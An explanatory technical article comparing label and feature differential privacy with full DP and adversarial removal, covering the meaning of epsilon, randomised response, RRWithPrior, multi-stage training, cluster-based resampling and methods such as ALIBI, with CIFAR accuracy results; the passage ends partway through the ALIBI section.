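# Protecting only labels or selected features in training data: differential privacy compared with adversarial removal

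## What differential privacy promises, and what changes when only part of a record is secret

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have adopted it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published advice on how to judge claims about it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). These claims can be stronger than the mathematics supports. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

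The usual differential privacy guarantee covers everything in a person's record. Often, though, the party one worries about already knows part of the record, and protecting only the secret part tends to reduce accuracy less.

A training set is a table in which each row, or record, describes one person or one event. The features are the columns that serve as inputs to the model, and the label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Online advertising is a standard example of a setting where only the label is private, and *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) uses it as motivation. When an ad network shows a user an ad (an "impression"), it knows which ad it was, on which page and at what time, because it served the ad. Only the advertiser knows whether the user went on to buy the product. A model that predicts purchases from impressions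 therefore learns from features the network already holds and labels that are private. The paper also describes a streaming service that knows what its subscribers watched but should not learn their ratings, and a survey in which income is secret but age and gender are not.

### The definition and its neighbours

Let A be a randomised training algorithm, so that two runs on the same data can give different models. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a survey of the field, state the definition that Dwork and co-workers introduced in 2006. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

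Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output here is the trained model. S might be the set of all models that predict a purchase for one particular impression, or any other set an attacker might look for. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal for every S, so the algorithm ignores its data and is useless. As ε grows, the model may depend more on any single record.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the part of one record that needs protection, so the inequality is meaningful only once that part is specified. In full DP it is the whole record, but there are two conventions for how neighbours differ. The first adds or removes one record, and the second replaces one record with a different one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with a given ε under the first convention has at most 2ε under the second. Ghazi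 and colleagues warn that their ε, which assumes replacement, is therefore not directly comparable with the values reported in earlier work on full DP.

Label DP keeps the same inequality and changes only which datasets count as neighbours, as *XMix* (2026), a paper on learning from very noisy labels, also observes. D and D′ now differ in the label of one record and are otherwise identical. In feature DP, they differ only in one record's values for the columns designated as secret.

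Label DP does not protect the rest of the record. An algorithm that publishes the complete table of impressions without the purchase column satisfies label DP with ε = 0, because that table is identical for any two neighbouring datasets. Label DP also doesn't hide who is in the data, since neighbouring datasets contain the same people. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DPMLBench*, trained image classifiers with a range of private algorithms and found that classifiers with label DP lost less accuracy than those with full DP but were more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a given record was in the training set. This may not matter in the ad example, because the network already knows whom it showed the ad to, but it would matter a great deal for a dataset of patients at a particular clinic.

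Full DP under the replacement convention gives label DP with the same ε, because two datasets that differ only in one label also differ in only one record.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. One user may see the same campaign twenty times, and a guarantee for each impression is then much weaker for the user. Ponomareva and colleagues give a case in which ε = 2 for a single example becomes ε = 40 for a person who contributes twenty.

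### What ε means for an attacker's beliefs

Take an attacker who knows every feature in the table and every label except that of one user, Alice. Only two datasets remain possible: D₁, in which Alice bought the product, and D₀, in which she did not. They are neighbours under label DP. The attacker sees the trained model θ and applies Bayes' rule:

Pr[D₁ | θ] / Pr[D₀ | θ] = (Pr[A(D₁) = θ] / Pr[A(D₀) = θ]) × (Pr[D₁] / Pr[D₀]).

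If δ is zero, the first factor on the right lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The model can therefore multiply or divide the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. For an initial belief p, the updated belief lies between p/(p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p/(p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves these bounds for an attacker who is unsure whether a person is in the dataset. The algebra is the same for any two neighbours. The paper also proves the converse, that if the bounds hold for every dataset, target and initial belief, the algorithm is differentially private with that ε. The bounds on belief are therefore equivalent to the definition of differential privacy.

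Suppose the attacker starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1 the odds can rise by a factor of 2.72, which gives 23%, or fall by the same factor, which gives 4%. Other values of ε give these ranges:

| ε | Lowest updated belief | Highest updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 99.96% |

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the blogger Ted also works out the case of ε = 5 and remarks that larger values get "scary quite fast". Such values are still common in deep learning. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, people who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners customarily accept anything up to 10. At ε = 10, the bound for Alice's label guarantees almost nothing. The model may leak far less than the bound allows, but the proof no longer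 rules out that it reveals her label.

Kazan and colleagues show that for ε = 1, the largest possible rise in belief is about 24.5 percentage points, from roughly 38% to 62%. A starting belief of 10% cannot rise by as many points.

The second parameter, δ, is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues describe it as the probability that the guarantee with ε alone fails. Kazan and colleagues call this kind of reading incorrect, but show that something close to it is true. In their example, a manager thinks it 50% likely that an employee gave a bad review, then sees a summary released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%, whereas it would be certain to stay in that range if δ were 0.

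How small δ must be depends on the number of records, n. Consider an algorithm that picks one of a million impressions at random and publishes whether that user made a purchase. Changing Alice's label affects the output only if the algorithm picks Alice, so it satisfies label DP with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, yet it reveals one user's label every time it runs. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2014) uses a mechanism of this kind to show what goes wrong when a definition tolerates an additive error of 1/n. The paper's analysis gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy a meaningful interpretation when δ is below about ε²/n, which is one in a hundred million for a million records and ε = 0.1.

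### Building private training from smaller parts

Two properties let engineers build a private system from private components. The first is post-processing, which means that further computation on a private output doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the secret data again. In label DP the features are not secret, so this computation can use them. Once an algorithm has produced a private version of the labels, any ordinary training method can combine it with the true features, for any number of passes, without increasing ε.

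Composition gives the overall guarantee when the same data is used more than once. If the ad network trains two models on the same purchases, each with ε = 1, the guarantee against an attacker who sees both is ε = 2, and the ceiling on a 10% belief rises from 23% to 45%. This follows because the two algorithms draw their randomness independently, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. For many small releases, the "advanced composition" formula that Kazan and colleagues quote gives a tighter bound than addition. A hundred releases with ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10, but the formula gives about 6.3, with a δ of one in a million. If the releases use separate groups of records, the ε values don't add, and the overall guarantee is the largest single ε.

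The protection also depends on who sees the raw data. In the central setting, a trusted curator holds all the true records and releases only the finished model. In the local setting, each person, or whoever holds that person's data, adds noise before sharing it, and the inequality must hold for any two values that one record could take. The classic local method is randomised response, which reports the true value with a set probability and a random other value otherwise. If the ad network itself must not learn about purchases, it cannot be the curator, and the advertiser has to add the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues note that local privacy usually reduces accuracy much more for the same task, because the noise must cover each record separately and not just the total.

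The usual way to train a neural network with full DP in the central setting is DP-SGD, which Abadi and co-workers adapted to deep learning in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction to shift the model's weights to reduce the error) and takes a small step. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the batch size and takes the step. Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise masks a contribution of that size. Composition gives the total privacy loss over all steps, and by post-processing the final model has the same guarantee. Each gradient depends on both the features and the label, so DP-SGD protects both, but this protection reduces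 accuracy. When Ghazi and colleagues surveyed published results in 2021, the best accuracy with full DP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 69.3% without outside data, compared with more than 95% for ordinary training.

### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sensitive data would be simpler, but a label can't be deleted because the model has to learn it. A sensitive feature can be deleted, but the other columns may still predict it. For example, statisticians estimate a person's race from surname and address by combining the frequency of surnames in each ethnic group with census figures on the make-up of each block. An organisation that deletes the race column but keeps names and addresses therefore still holds most of the data needed to estimate race.

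*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) measured how much such correlations contribute to attribute inference attacks, in which someone who knows most of a training record queries the model to recover the rest. The study compared four existing attacks with plain imputation, which predicts the missing value from the known ones without using the model. Imputation beat three of the attacks and roughly matched the fourth, so attackers who could only query the model learned little from it that they could not have inferred from the correlations. The study also developed attacks that inspect the model's internals, and these extract more, so the result does not show that models in general are safe.

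### A memorised record and a pattern in the population

An attacker can learn Alice's secret from a model in two ways. Suppose the model has learned that users who see an ad for a pram on their phones after midnight buy the pram 60% of the time. Alice fits this description, so anyone who enters her features into the model will conclude that she probably bought it. They would reach the same conclusion if her record had never been in the training set. Now suppose the model predicts 60% for everyone else like Alice but 99% for Alice herself. The extra confidence comes from her own label, which the model has memorised.

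Differential privacy limits what can be learned about a person because their data was included, but deliberately allows inferences about them from general findings. Dwork (2011) explains why with an example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. This would happen even if Mary had not taken part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her, since it leads her to join a programme to give up smoking. A rule that forbade such inferences would also forbid the study.

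This point has caused disputes. In 2021, a working paper by Kenny and others reported that the race of North Carolina voters could be predicted from name and address about as accurately with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and took this as a sign that the protection was incomplete. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that the result showed the system working as intended. The predictor, they argued, captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and would give a different answer if the person moved house.

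The figures of 4% and 23% apply to an attacker who already knows everybody else's label, and hence the general pattern, and has only Alice's label left to learn. An attacker who has never heard of the midnight pram buyers may jump from 10% to 60% on seeing the model, however small ε is. Kazan and colleagues point out that extending the bounds to an attacker who knows less takes an extra assumption, for instance that the attacker regards the records as independent of one another. An attacker who is still learning the pattern does not regard them that way, so Ted's statement that the bounds still hold for less informed attackers is too strong.

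For attackers in general, then, comparing beliefs before and after the release is the wrong test, because it counts every new piece of general knowledge as a violation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes this argument in connection with the 2020 census. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare two beliefs held after the release: the one the attacker forms from the actual output, and the one the attacker would have formed if the algorithm had run without Alice's data. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (2026) bases its measure of disclosure risk on the same comparison. Label DP uses a narrower counterfactual, in which Alice's impression stays in the dataset and only her label changes.

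Anyone who tests a model by attacking it needs an equivalent correction. A label inference attack tries to recover the labels of training records from the model and the known features, and it will often succeed against a good model simply because the model predicts well. A more informative measure is the attacker's advantage, which is the improvement over the best guess possible without the model. Even a careful test of this kind, known as a privacy audit, gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss, because it measures the loss on particular inputs. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) contrasts this with differential privacy, which gives an upper bound for all inputs.

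None of this helps a person who objects to the inference itself, whatever its source. A job applicant, for example, has reason to object if a model can work out their race from their address. Adversarial removal tries to prevent such inferences. It trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, so that a second network trained alongside it fails to predict the sensitive attribute from the vector. The evidence for its protection is the measured error rate of the attackers somebody has tried, whereas differential privacy has a proof that covers every attacker.

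## Randomising the labels before training: randomised response on CIFAR-10

The simplest way to protect a label is to replace it with a random one some of the time, before training. This idea is older than differential privacy. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response to get honest answers to awkward survey questions, such as those about income. In the yes-or-no version, each respondent answers truthfully with a set probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer, and the interviewer never learns which.

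The survey can still estimate how many people evaded tax because the interviewer knows how often respondents give the wrong answer. Suppose respondents tell the truth 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 1, and 20% of them have evaded tax. The expected share of "yes" answers is 0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.269, or about 36%. An interviewer who observes 36% can solve the same equation for the share of evaders and get 20%. The estimate is less precise, however, and with these numbers the survey needs almost seven times as many respondents as a truthful one for the same sampling error.

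According to *Label differential privacy via clustering* (Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2021), Chaudhuri and Hsu introduced label DP in 2011 and proved a lower bound on the error of any learner that satisfies it. In 2021, Ghazi and colleagues used randomised response to train deep networks with label DP, and improved on Warner's method by using what the features already reveal about each label.

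### Randomised response with K classes

Let y be the true label, one of K classes, and let ỹ be the noisy label that replaces it. Randomised response draws ỹ with these probabilities:

Randomised response replaces the true label y with a label ỹ, which equals y with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and equals each of the other K − 1 classes with probability 1 / (e^ε + K − 1).

With ten classes and ε = 1, randomised response keeps the true label 23% of the time and outputs each wrong class 8.5% of the time. With ε = 3, it keeps the true label 69% of the time. For the same ε, it keeps fewer true labels when there are more classes, because there are more wrong labels to choose from. With 100 classes and ε = 1, it keeps only 2.7% of the labels.

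Randomised response satisfies label DP with δ = 0. A given noisy label ỹ has probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) if it is the true label and 1 / (e^ε + K − 1) if it is not, so changing the true label multiplies or divides this probability by at most e^ε. Each label receives independent noise, so the probability of a complete list of noisy labels is a product with one factor per record. If two neighbouring datasets differ only in Alice's label, only her factor can differ, so the ratio of the two products is also at most e^ε. Summing over lists extends this bound to any set of outputs. Training a model on the noisy labels is post-processing, so the model has the same guarantee.

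This bound is exact for anyone who sees the noisy labels. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* audited randomised response on synthetic data and measured a privacy loss close to the stated ε for values between 1 and 4. Someone who sees only the trained model usually learns less. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy labels with ε = 1, the audit measured a privacy loss of 0.43. But it measured only 2.13 for a network trained on the true labels, so this attack misses much of the privacy loss.

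### Using a prior to keep more of the true labels

Plain randomised response treats all K classes as equally plausible. Often they aren't. A blurry photograph may obviously show an animal, in which case there is little point in ever reporting "truck". Ghazi and colleagues use this kind of knowledge in an algorithm called RRWithPrior. It needs a prior for each record, meaning a probability for each class that does not depend on the record's own secret label, and works as follows:

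1. Rank the classes from most to least likely under the prior.
2. For each k from 1 to K, add up the prior probabilities of the k likeliest classes and multiply the sum by e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). Call the result w_k.
3. Choose the k with the largest w_k.
4. If the true label is among the k likeliest classes, apply randomised response to those k classes only. If it is not, report one of the k at random, each with equal probability.

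If the prior is right, w_k is the probability that the noisy label is the true one. Take ten classes with ε = 1 and a prior of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 spread evenly over the other eight:

| k | Prior probability covered | Chance that a covered label survives | w_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.731 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.576 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.232 | 0.23 |

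The algorithm picks k = 2. If the photograph shows a cat, the algorithm reports "cat" 73% of the time and "dog" 27% of the time. If it shows a frog, the algorithm reports "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, so the label is certain to be wrong. Overall, the noisy label is right 66% of the time, compared with 23% without the prior.

The privacy argument barely changes. The choice of k depends on the prior, not on the label. Once k is fixed, the algorithm reports each of the k classes with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) if that class is the true label, 1 / (e^ε + k − 1) if the true label is another of the k, and 1/k if the true label is outside them. Since 1/k falls between the other two values, no two of these probabilities differ by more than a factor of e^ε.

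Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other mechanism with the same ε has a higher chance of reporting the true label, provided the label really follows the prior. To see why, write q_y for the probability that a mechanism reports class y when y is true. Differential privacy forces it to report y with probability at least e^−ε q_y when some other class is true. Since the probabilities of all reports add up to 1, each class y gives a constraint:

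q_y + e^−ε × (sum of q_j over all other classes j) ≤ 1.

The aim is to maximise the sum of p_y q_y, where p_y is the prior probability of class y. This is a linear programme, so an optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region. At every corner except the one where all the q's are zero, some set of k classes has q = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and all other classes have q = 0. For each k, the best set is the k most likely classes, for which the sum equals w_k.

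The theorem maximises the number of correct labels, which is not always what a learner needs. Comparing w₁ with w₂ shows that k = 1 is optimal whenever the most likely class is more than e^ε times as probable as the second most likely. The algorithm then reports the most likely class whatever the true label is, so its output may well be correct but contains no information from the label.

In *BlockRR*, Liu and Ding (2026) show the damage this can do when every record has the same prior. They removed training images from CIFAR-10 so that six classes kept 4,500 to 5,000 images each and the other four kept 1,000 to 1,500. They used the estimated frequency of each class as the prior for every image. With the true frequencies and ε = 2, the formula selects exactly the six common classes, so the four rare ones disappear from the training labels. Accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 50% with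 RRWithPrior and 76% with plain randomised response. Liu and Ding's own mechanism, which randomises common and rare classes by different rules, avoided the collapse and reached 74%, slightly below plain randomised response.

The problem would be worse for advertising data. If 3% of impressions lead to a click and every impression has that same prior, "no click" is 32 times as likely as "click", so RRWithPrior always outputs "no click" for any ε below about 3.5. This would explain why *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* got nothing meaningful at ε = 2 or below from one-stage training with a prior from domain knowledge on click data with 3% positives.

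### Multi-stage training

A useful prior, then, has to differ from record to record, and usually nobody has one at the start. Ghazi and colleagues obtain it from the private training itself, using a procedure called LP-MST (label privacy multi-stage training). In the two-stage version, they split the records into two parts without looking at the labels. They apply plain randomised response to the first part and train a model on the result. This model predicts class probabilities for each record in the second part, and RRWithPrior uses these as priors to randomise that part's labels. Finally, they train a second model on the noisy labels from both parts.

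The total privacy loss over the two rounds of randomisation stays at ε because the algorithm uses each true label only once. Suppose Alice's record is in the second part. The first model depends only on other people's labels, so it has the same distribution whether or not she bought the product. RRWithPrior then uses her label to draw one noisy label, with a privacy loss of ε, and everything afterwards is post-processing. If her record is in the first part, her noisy label affects the first model and, through it, the priors for everyone in the second part, but this is also post-processing. If the second stage drew new noisy labels from the first part's true labels, the privacy loss for those records would be 2ε.

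The guarantee holds even if someone publishes all the models and noisy labels, and the training algorithm itself needn't be private. In DP-SGD it must be, because the algorithm computes new gradients from the raw data at every step. Like plain randomised response, the method works without a trusted curator. The ad network can send the first model to the advertiser, who uses it to randomise the remaining purchase labels.

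On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, the first stage used 65% of the training images. Its model ranked the true class in its top two for about 90% of test images, and RRWithPrior kept an average of 1.86 classes for each of the remaining training images. If it kept exactly two classes for every image and they included the true class 90% of the time, about 79% of the noisy labels would be correct, compared with 45% for plain randomised response. The first model trains on fewer images than a single-stage model would, but the more accurate labels in the second stage more than compensate.

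Some of the gain comes from processing the noisy labels further, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Before the second stage, Ghazi and colleagues discard first-part labels that are implausible given the first model's predictions. They also train with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, because an ordinary network tends to memorise wrong labels. A third stage added one or two percentage points in the cases they tried, and using more than four stages brought diminishing returns on some datasets.

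### Accuracy in 2021 and since

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Its labels, such as "frog" and "truck", are not sensitive, but researchers treat them as secret for the experiment. CIFAR-100 is the same size but harder, with 100 classes. The table lists the test accuracy that Ghazi and colleagues reported alongside the share of labels that plain randomised response (one-stage training) leaves intact.

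| ε | CIFAR-10: labels intact | One stage | Two stages | CIFAR-100: labels intact | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 45.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 6.9% | – | – |
| 3 | 69.1% | 89.9% | 92.2% | 16.9% | 21.0% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 35.5% | 46.3% | 50.2% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
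| No noise | 100% | 95.0% | – | 100% | 76.4% | – |

A network can be right far more often than its training labels. At ε = 1, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, but the wrong labels are spread over the other nine classes, so "frog" is still the most common label among pictures of frogs. The second stage helps most when the noise is heavy, and at ε = 8 it makes no difference or hurts slightly.

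At ε = 3, two-stage training was 23 points ahead of 69.3%, the best published result with full DP at the time. The caveat from Ghazi and colleagues about comparing ε values applies here, but converting to their convention would not favour the older methods, because it could up to double their ε. The difference in networks is a bigger problem for the comparison. Private algorithms at the time could handle only simplified architectures, and two of the baseline networks reached 77% and 80% without privacy, while the ResNet18 network in the label DP experiments reached 95%. Part of the gap therefore comes from the networks rather than from protecting only the labels.

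A second reservation is that Ghazi and colleagues chose settings such as the strength of mixup by looking at results, and their ε does not include the information this choice leaks. They note that a rigorous system would have to tune its settings privately too. The same reservation applies to much of this literature.

The accuracy gap between full DP and label DP has narrowed somewhat. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, about seven points below what two-stage label DP achieved in 2021.

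Research on noisy labels has moved much further. Randomised response produces what that field calls symmetric noise, in which a fraction η of the labels is redrawn at random from all K classes. As *XMix* shows, the two match when η = K / (e^ε + K − 1), so ε = 1 with ten classes corresponds to 85% noise. Any method that tolerates such noise is also a method for label DP, with no change to the proof. Solving the formula for ε turns the noise levels in XMix's experiments into privacy levels:

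| Noise rate | ε with 10 classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ε with 100 classes | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 96.3% | 3.26 | 75.2% |
| 90% | 0.75 | 95.9% | 2.49 | 68.0% |
| 92% | 0.63 | 93.9% | 2.27 | 64.1% |
| 95% | 0.42 | 92.7% | 1.83 | 31.4% |
| 98% | 0.19 | 56.5% | – | – |

At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy has risen from 64% in 2021 to about 96%. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, it has risen from 29% to about 70%. A model with 96% accuracy will also usually predict a training image's secret label correctly from the image alone, an inference that label DP permits.

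XMix first selects images whose noisy labels the network fits easily, since these labels are more likely to be right. It then adds neighbours of these images that have the same noisy label. Neighbours are images that are similar according to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. For the remaining images, XMix ignores the noisy labels and infers new ones from each image's neighbours. DINOv2 was trained on outside images, which the 2021 results in the table did not use, but this accounts for little of the progress. ProMix, which the best version of XMix builds on, reached 93.4% at 90% noise without the neighbour steps.

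This success depends on the fact that a photograph almost completely determines its label. Once a method has grouped similar pictures of frogs, a few correct labels are enough to label the whole group. Purchases lack this property, because two users with identical features may well make different decisions about a pram, and grouping similar users cannot recover which of them bought it. For such labels, the noise has to average out over many records, as in Warner's survey.

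### Why labels are cheaper to protect

Part of the theory explains why label DP costs less accuracy than full DP, and part of it suggests that the saving has limits.

Start with a model that has p adjustable parameters and a convex loss, which means that the training problem has no false minima. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Ghazi and colleagues prove that with n records, label DP allows an excess error on new data of

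K / (ε√n).

For full DP, the best possible bound is

1/√n + √p / (εn).

The number of parameters, p, appears only in the bound for full DP. This is because, when the features are public, a record can contribute only K different gradients at any step, one for each possible label, and the noise has to hide which one occurred. When the features are secret, the gradient could point anywhere in a p-dimensional space, so DP-SGD adds noise in all p dimensions.

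The algorithm behind the label DP bound is close to Warner's. It draws a noisy label ỹ for each record, and then corrects the gradient for the known error rate. If g(k) is the gradient that label k would produce, the corrected gradient is

[(e^ε + K − 1) · g(ỹ) − (g(1) + … + g(K))] / (e^ε − 1).

This equals the gradient for the true label when averaged over the noise. It varies more from draw to draw than the true gradient does, which is why the error contains the factor K/ε.

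The bound for label DP does not contain p, but it is smaller than the bound for full DP only when p exceeds roughly K²n, because the error term with √p shrinks faster as data accumulates. With ten classes and 50,000 records, that threshold is five million parameters. For a small model on a large dataset, the algorithm for full DP has the better bound, and one can use it to protect labels too, because full DP implies label DP. Neural networks are not convex, so for them this comparison is at most a guide.

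Without privacy, a family of classifiers can be learned from a finite amount of data if its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is finite. In an older result, Beimel and co-workers proved that the same condition suffices for label DP, whereas it does not suffice for full DP. For example, cut-offs on a line, which label numbers above some value "yes" and numbers below it "no", have a VC dimension of 1. If the features are public, a learner can look at the data points and consider just one cut-off in each gap between them, which reduces infinitely many candidates to a finite list without any loss of privacy. If the features are secret, even this list would leak information, and no algorithm with full DP can learn cut-offs over the whole line. Beimel's own method is impractical because, as Esfandiari and colleagues point out, it has to choose among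 a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, studied how fast the error of the best possible algorithm falls as the number of records N grows. They assumed only that the quantity to be learned changes smoothly with the features, without fixing the form of the model. The rate depends on whether there is a trusted curator.

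In the local setting, where noise is added before anyone collects the data, protecting only labels takes much less data than protecting the features too. For predicting a number with bounded noise from d features, the excess error shrinks like (Nε²)^(−2β/(2β+d)) with label DP and like (Nε²)^(−2β/(2β+2d)) with full DP, where β measures smoothness. Randomising each person's features therefore slows learning roughly as much as doubling the number of features would. With d = 10 and β = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as much data under label DP, the same as without any privacy, and 2,048 times as much under full DP.

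In the central setting, as the dataset grows, the error falls at the same rate whether the guarantee covers only labels or whole records, so label DP reduces it by at most a constant factor. The error added by privacy also shrinks faster than the non-private error, so with enough data the added error becomes negligible under either guarantee.

The two earlier results, which found large advantages in the central setting, rest on different assumptions, so they don't necessarily contradict this one. Zhao and colleagues keep the number of features fixed while N grows, and they assume that the data points cover the feature space fairly evenly, which they call quite a strong assumption. It excludes the distributions that make cut-offs unlearnable with full DP. The bound of Ghazi and colleagues matters when a model has very many parameters relative to its data, as is usual in deep learning. A constant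 factor can also matter a lot at 50,000 records. Still, the practical lesson from Zhao and colleagues is plausible: giving up protection for the features helps most when no trusted curator is available, and an organisation that has both a curator and plenty of data should check whether it needs to give up that protection at all.

### Resampling labels within clusters

RRWithPrior uses the features to narrow down the plausible labels, while Esfandiari and colleagues use them to group similar records. In their example, a hospital wants outside experts to build a diagnostic model for a rare illness from data on age, sex and race. The hospital clusters patients with similar features and estimates how common each label is in each cluster, adding a little noise to the estimates. It keeps each patient's label with probability 1 − λ and otherwise replaces it with a random draw from the estimated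 distribution for that patient's cluster. The experts receive the noisy table and a modified loss function that can correct for the noise.

A wrong label from the same cluster is a plausible label, so it distorts the data less than one chosen uniformly. But plausibility can endanger privacy. If nobody else in a cluster had the illness and the estimated probability of drawing it were zero, a label of "ill" would have to be true. The algorithm therefore keeps every probability above a floor τ. A given label then has probability at most 1 + (1 − λ)/(λτ) times as high when it is true as when it is false, and the total cost is

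ε = log(1 + (1 − λ)/(λτ)) + 1/σ,

where 1/σ pays for the noisy estimates. If all K classes have probability 1/K and no estimates are needed, the formula reduces to ordinary randomised response.

Swapping labels among patients in the same cluster does hardly any harm if they all have the same chance of being ill. If their chances differ and the loss function makes no correction, some error remains however much data the hospital collects. A full correction removes that error but slows down learning. In experiments on real data, Esfandiari and colleagues found a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy with this method than with uniform randomised response or DP-SGD.

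Ghazi and colleagues used clusters to obtain priors for RRWithPrior. They divided the CIFAR-10 images into 100 groups of 500 on average, using an encoder trained without labels, and used noisy counts of the classes in each group as the priors. Each true label is used twice here, once in the counts and once in RRWithPrior, so the ε values of the two steps add up. However, the counts need very little of the privacy budget, because at ε = 0.05 the noise on each count is typically around 40, which is small compared with several hundred images of the same class. These priors helped most when the total ε was very small, and at ε = 8 they gave worse results than using no prior.

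### Labels that are numbers

Many secret labels are amounts, such as an income or the value of a purchase, which can be treated as classes. Ghazi and colleagues did this with film ratings from one to five stars. At ε = 3, their two-stage model had a typical error of 0.89 stars, against 0.915 for an earlier method with full DP and an ε of at least 10. But a finer scale needs more classes, and each additional class lowers the chance that randomised response keeps the true one. *RPWithPrior* (Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a 2022 method, RR-on-Bins, that limits the number of classes by sorting the values into a few bins and applying randomised response to the bins.

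Liu and Huang do not use bins. They choose an interval from A₁ to A₂ that contains most of the values, and a distance ζ that counts as close. If the true value is inside the interval, the noisy value can fall anywhere between A₁ − ζ and A₂ + ζ, but each point within ζ of the true value is e^ε times as likely as each point further away. The privacy guarantee follows from this ratio. If the true value is outside the interval, the noisy value can be drawn uniformly from the same range.

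The probability that the randomised label is within ζ of the true one is 2ζ / (2ζ + e^−ε(A₂ − A₁)). For incomes between $20,000 and $120,000 and a ζ of $10,000, this is 35% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 3, compared with 17% for a number drawn uniformly from the range. A wider interval covers more people but lowers this probability for each of them. The choice of k in RRWithPrior involves the same trade-off. Liu and Huang choose the interval that maximises the share of people covered multiplied by this probability, using a noisy histogram of the labels if they have no prior.

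They report lower prediction errors than RR-on-Bins and methods that only add noise to the value, on data about crime rates, house prices and online sales. One weakness of the formula is that it makes noisy labels too low on average near the top of the interval, where most of the possible wrong values are below the true one, and too high near the bottom. A model trained on such labels without a correction will tend to underestimate high incomes and overestimate low ones. Badanidiyuru and co-workers had addressed this kind of problem in 2023 by requiring the noisy labels in RR-on-Bins to be right on average.

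## Noisy soft labels, teacher votes and noisy gradients: ALIBI, PATE-FM and LabelDP-Pro

Randomised response replaces each label before training begins, but noise can also be added at other points. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) proposed two methods. ALIBI adds noise to each label once and keeps refining its estimate of the label during training. PATE-FM trains many models on the true labels and adds noise to their combined predictions. A later method, LabelDP-Pro, adds noise to gradients, as DP-SGD does, and then uses the public features to remove some of that noise.

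### ALIBI: one draw of noise, many estimates

ALIBI (additive Laplace with iterative Bayesian inference) writes each label as a one-hot vector, a list of K numbers with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. It then adds independent Laplace noise with scale λ = 2/ε to each number, so the density of a deviation z is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ).

Changing a label turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. Each change multiplies or divides the density of any noisy vector by at most e^(1/λ). Together they change it by a factor of at most e^(2/λ) = e^ε, so the noisy vectors satisfy label DP with δ = 0.

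At ε = 2 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, more than the difference between 0 and 1, so a noisy vector is weak evidence on its own. ALIBI combines it with the model's current prediction. Let o be the noisy vector and p(c) the probability that the model assigns to class c on the basis of the features. With p(c) as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | o) = p(c) · e^(s_c/λ) / [sum over all classes k of p(k) · e^(s_k/λ)], where s_c = |o_c| − |o_c − 1|.

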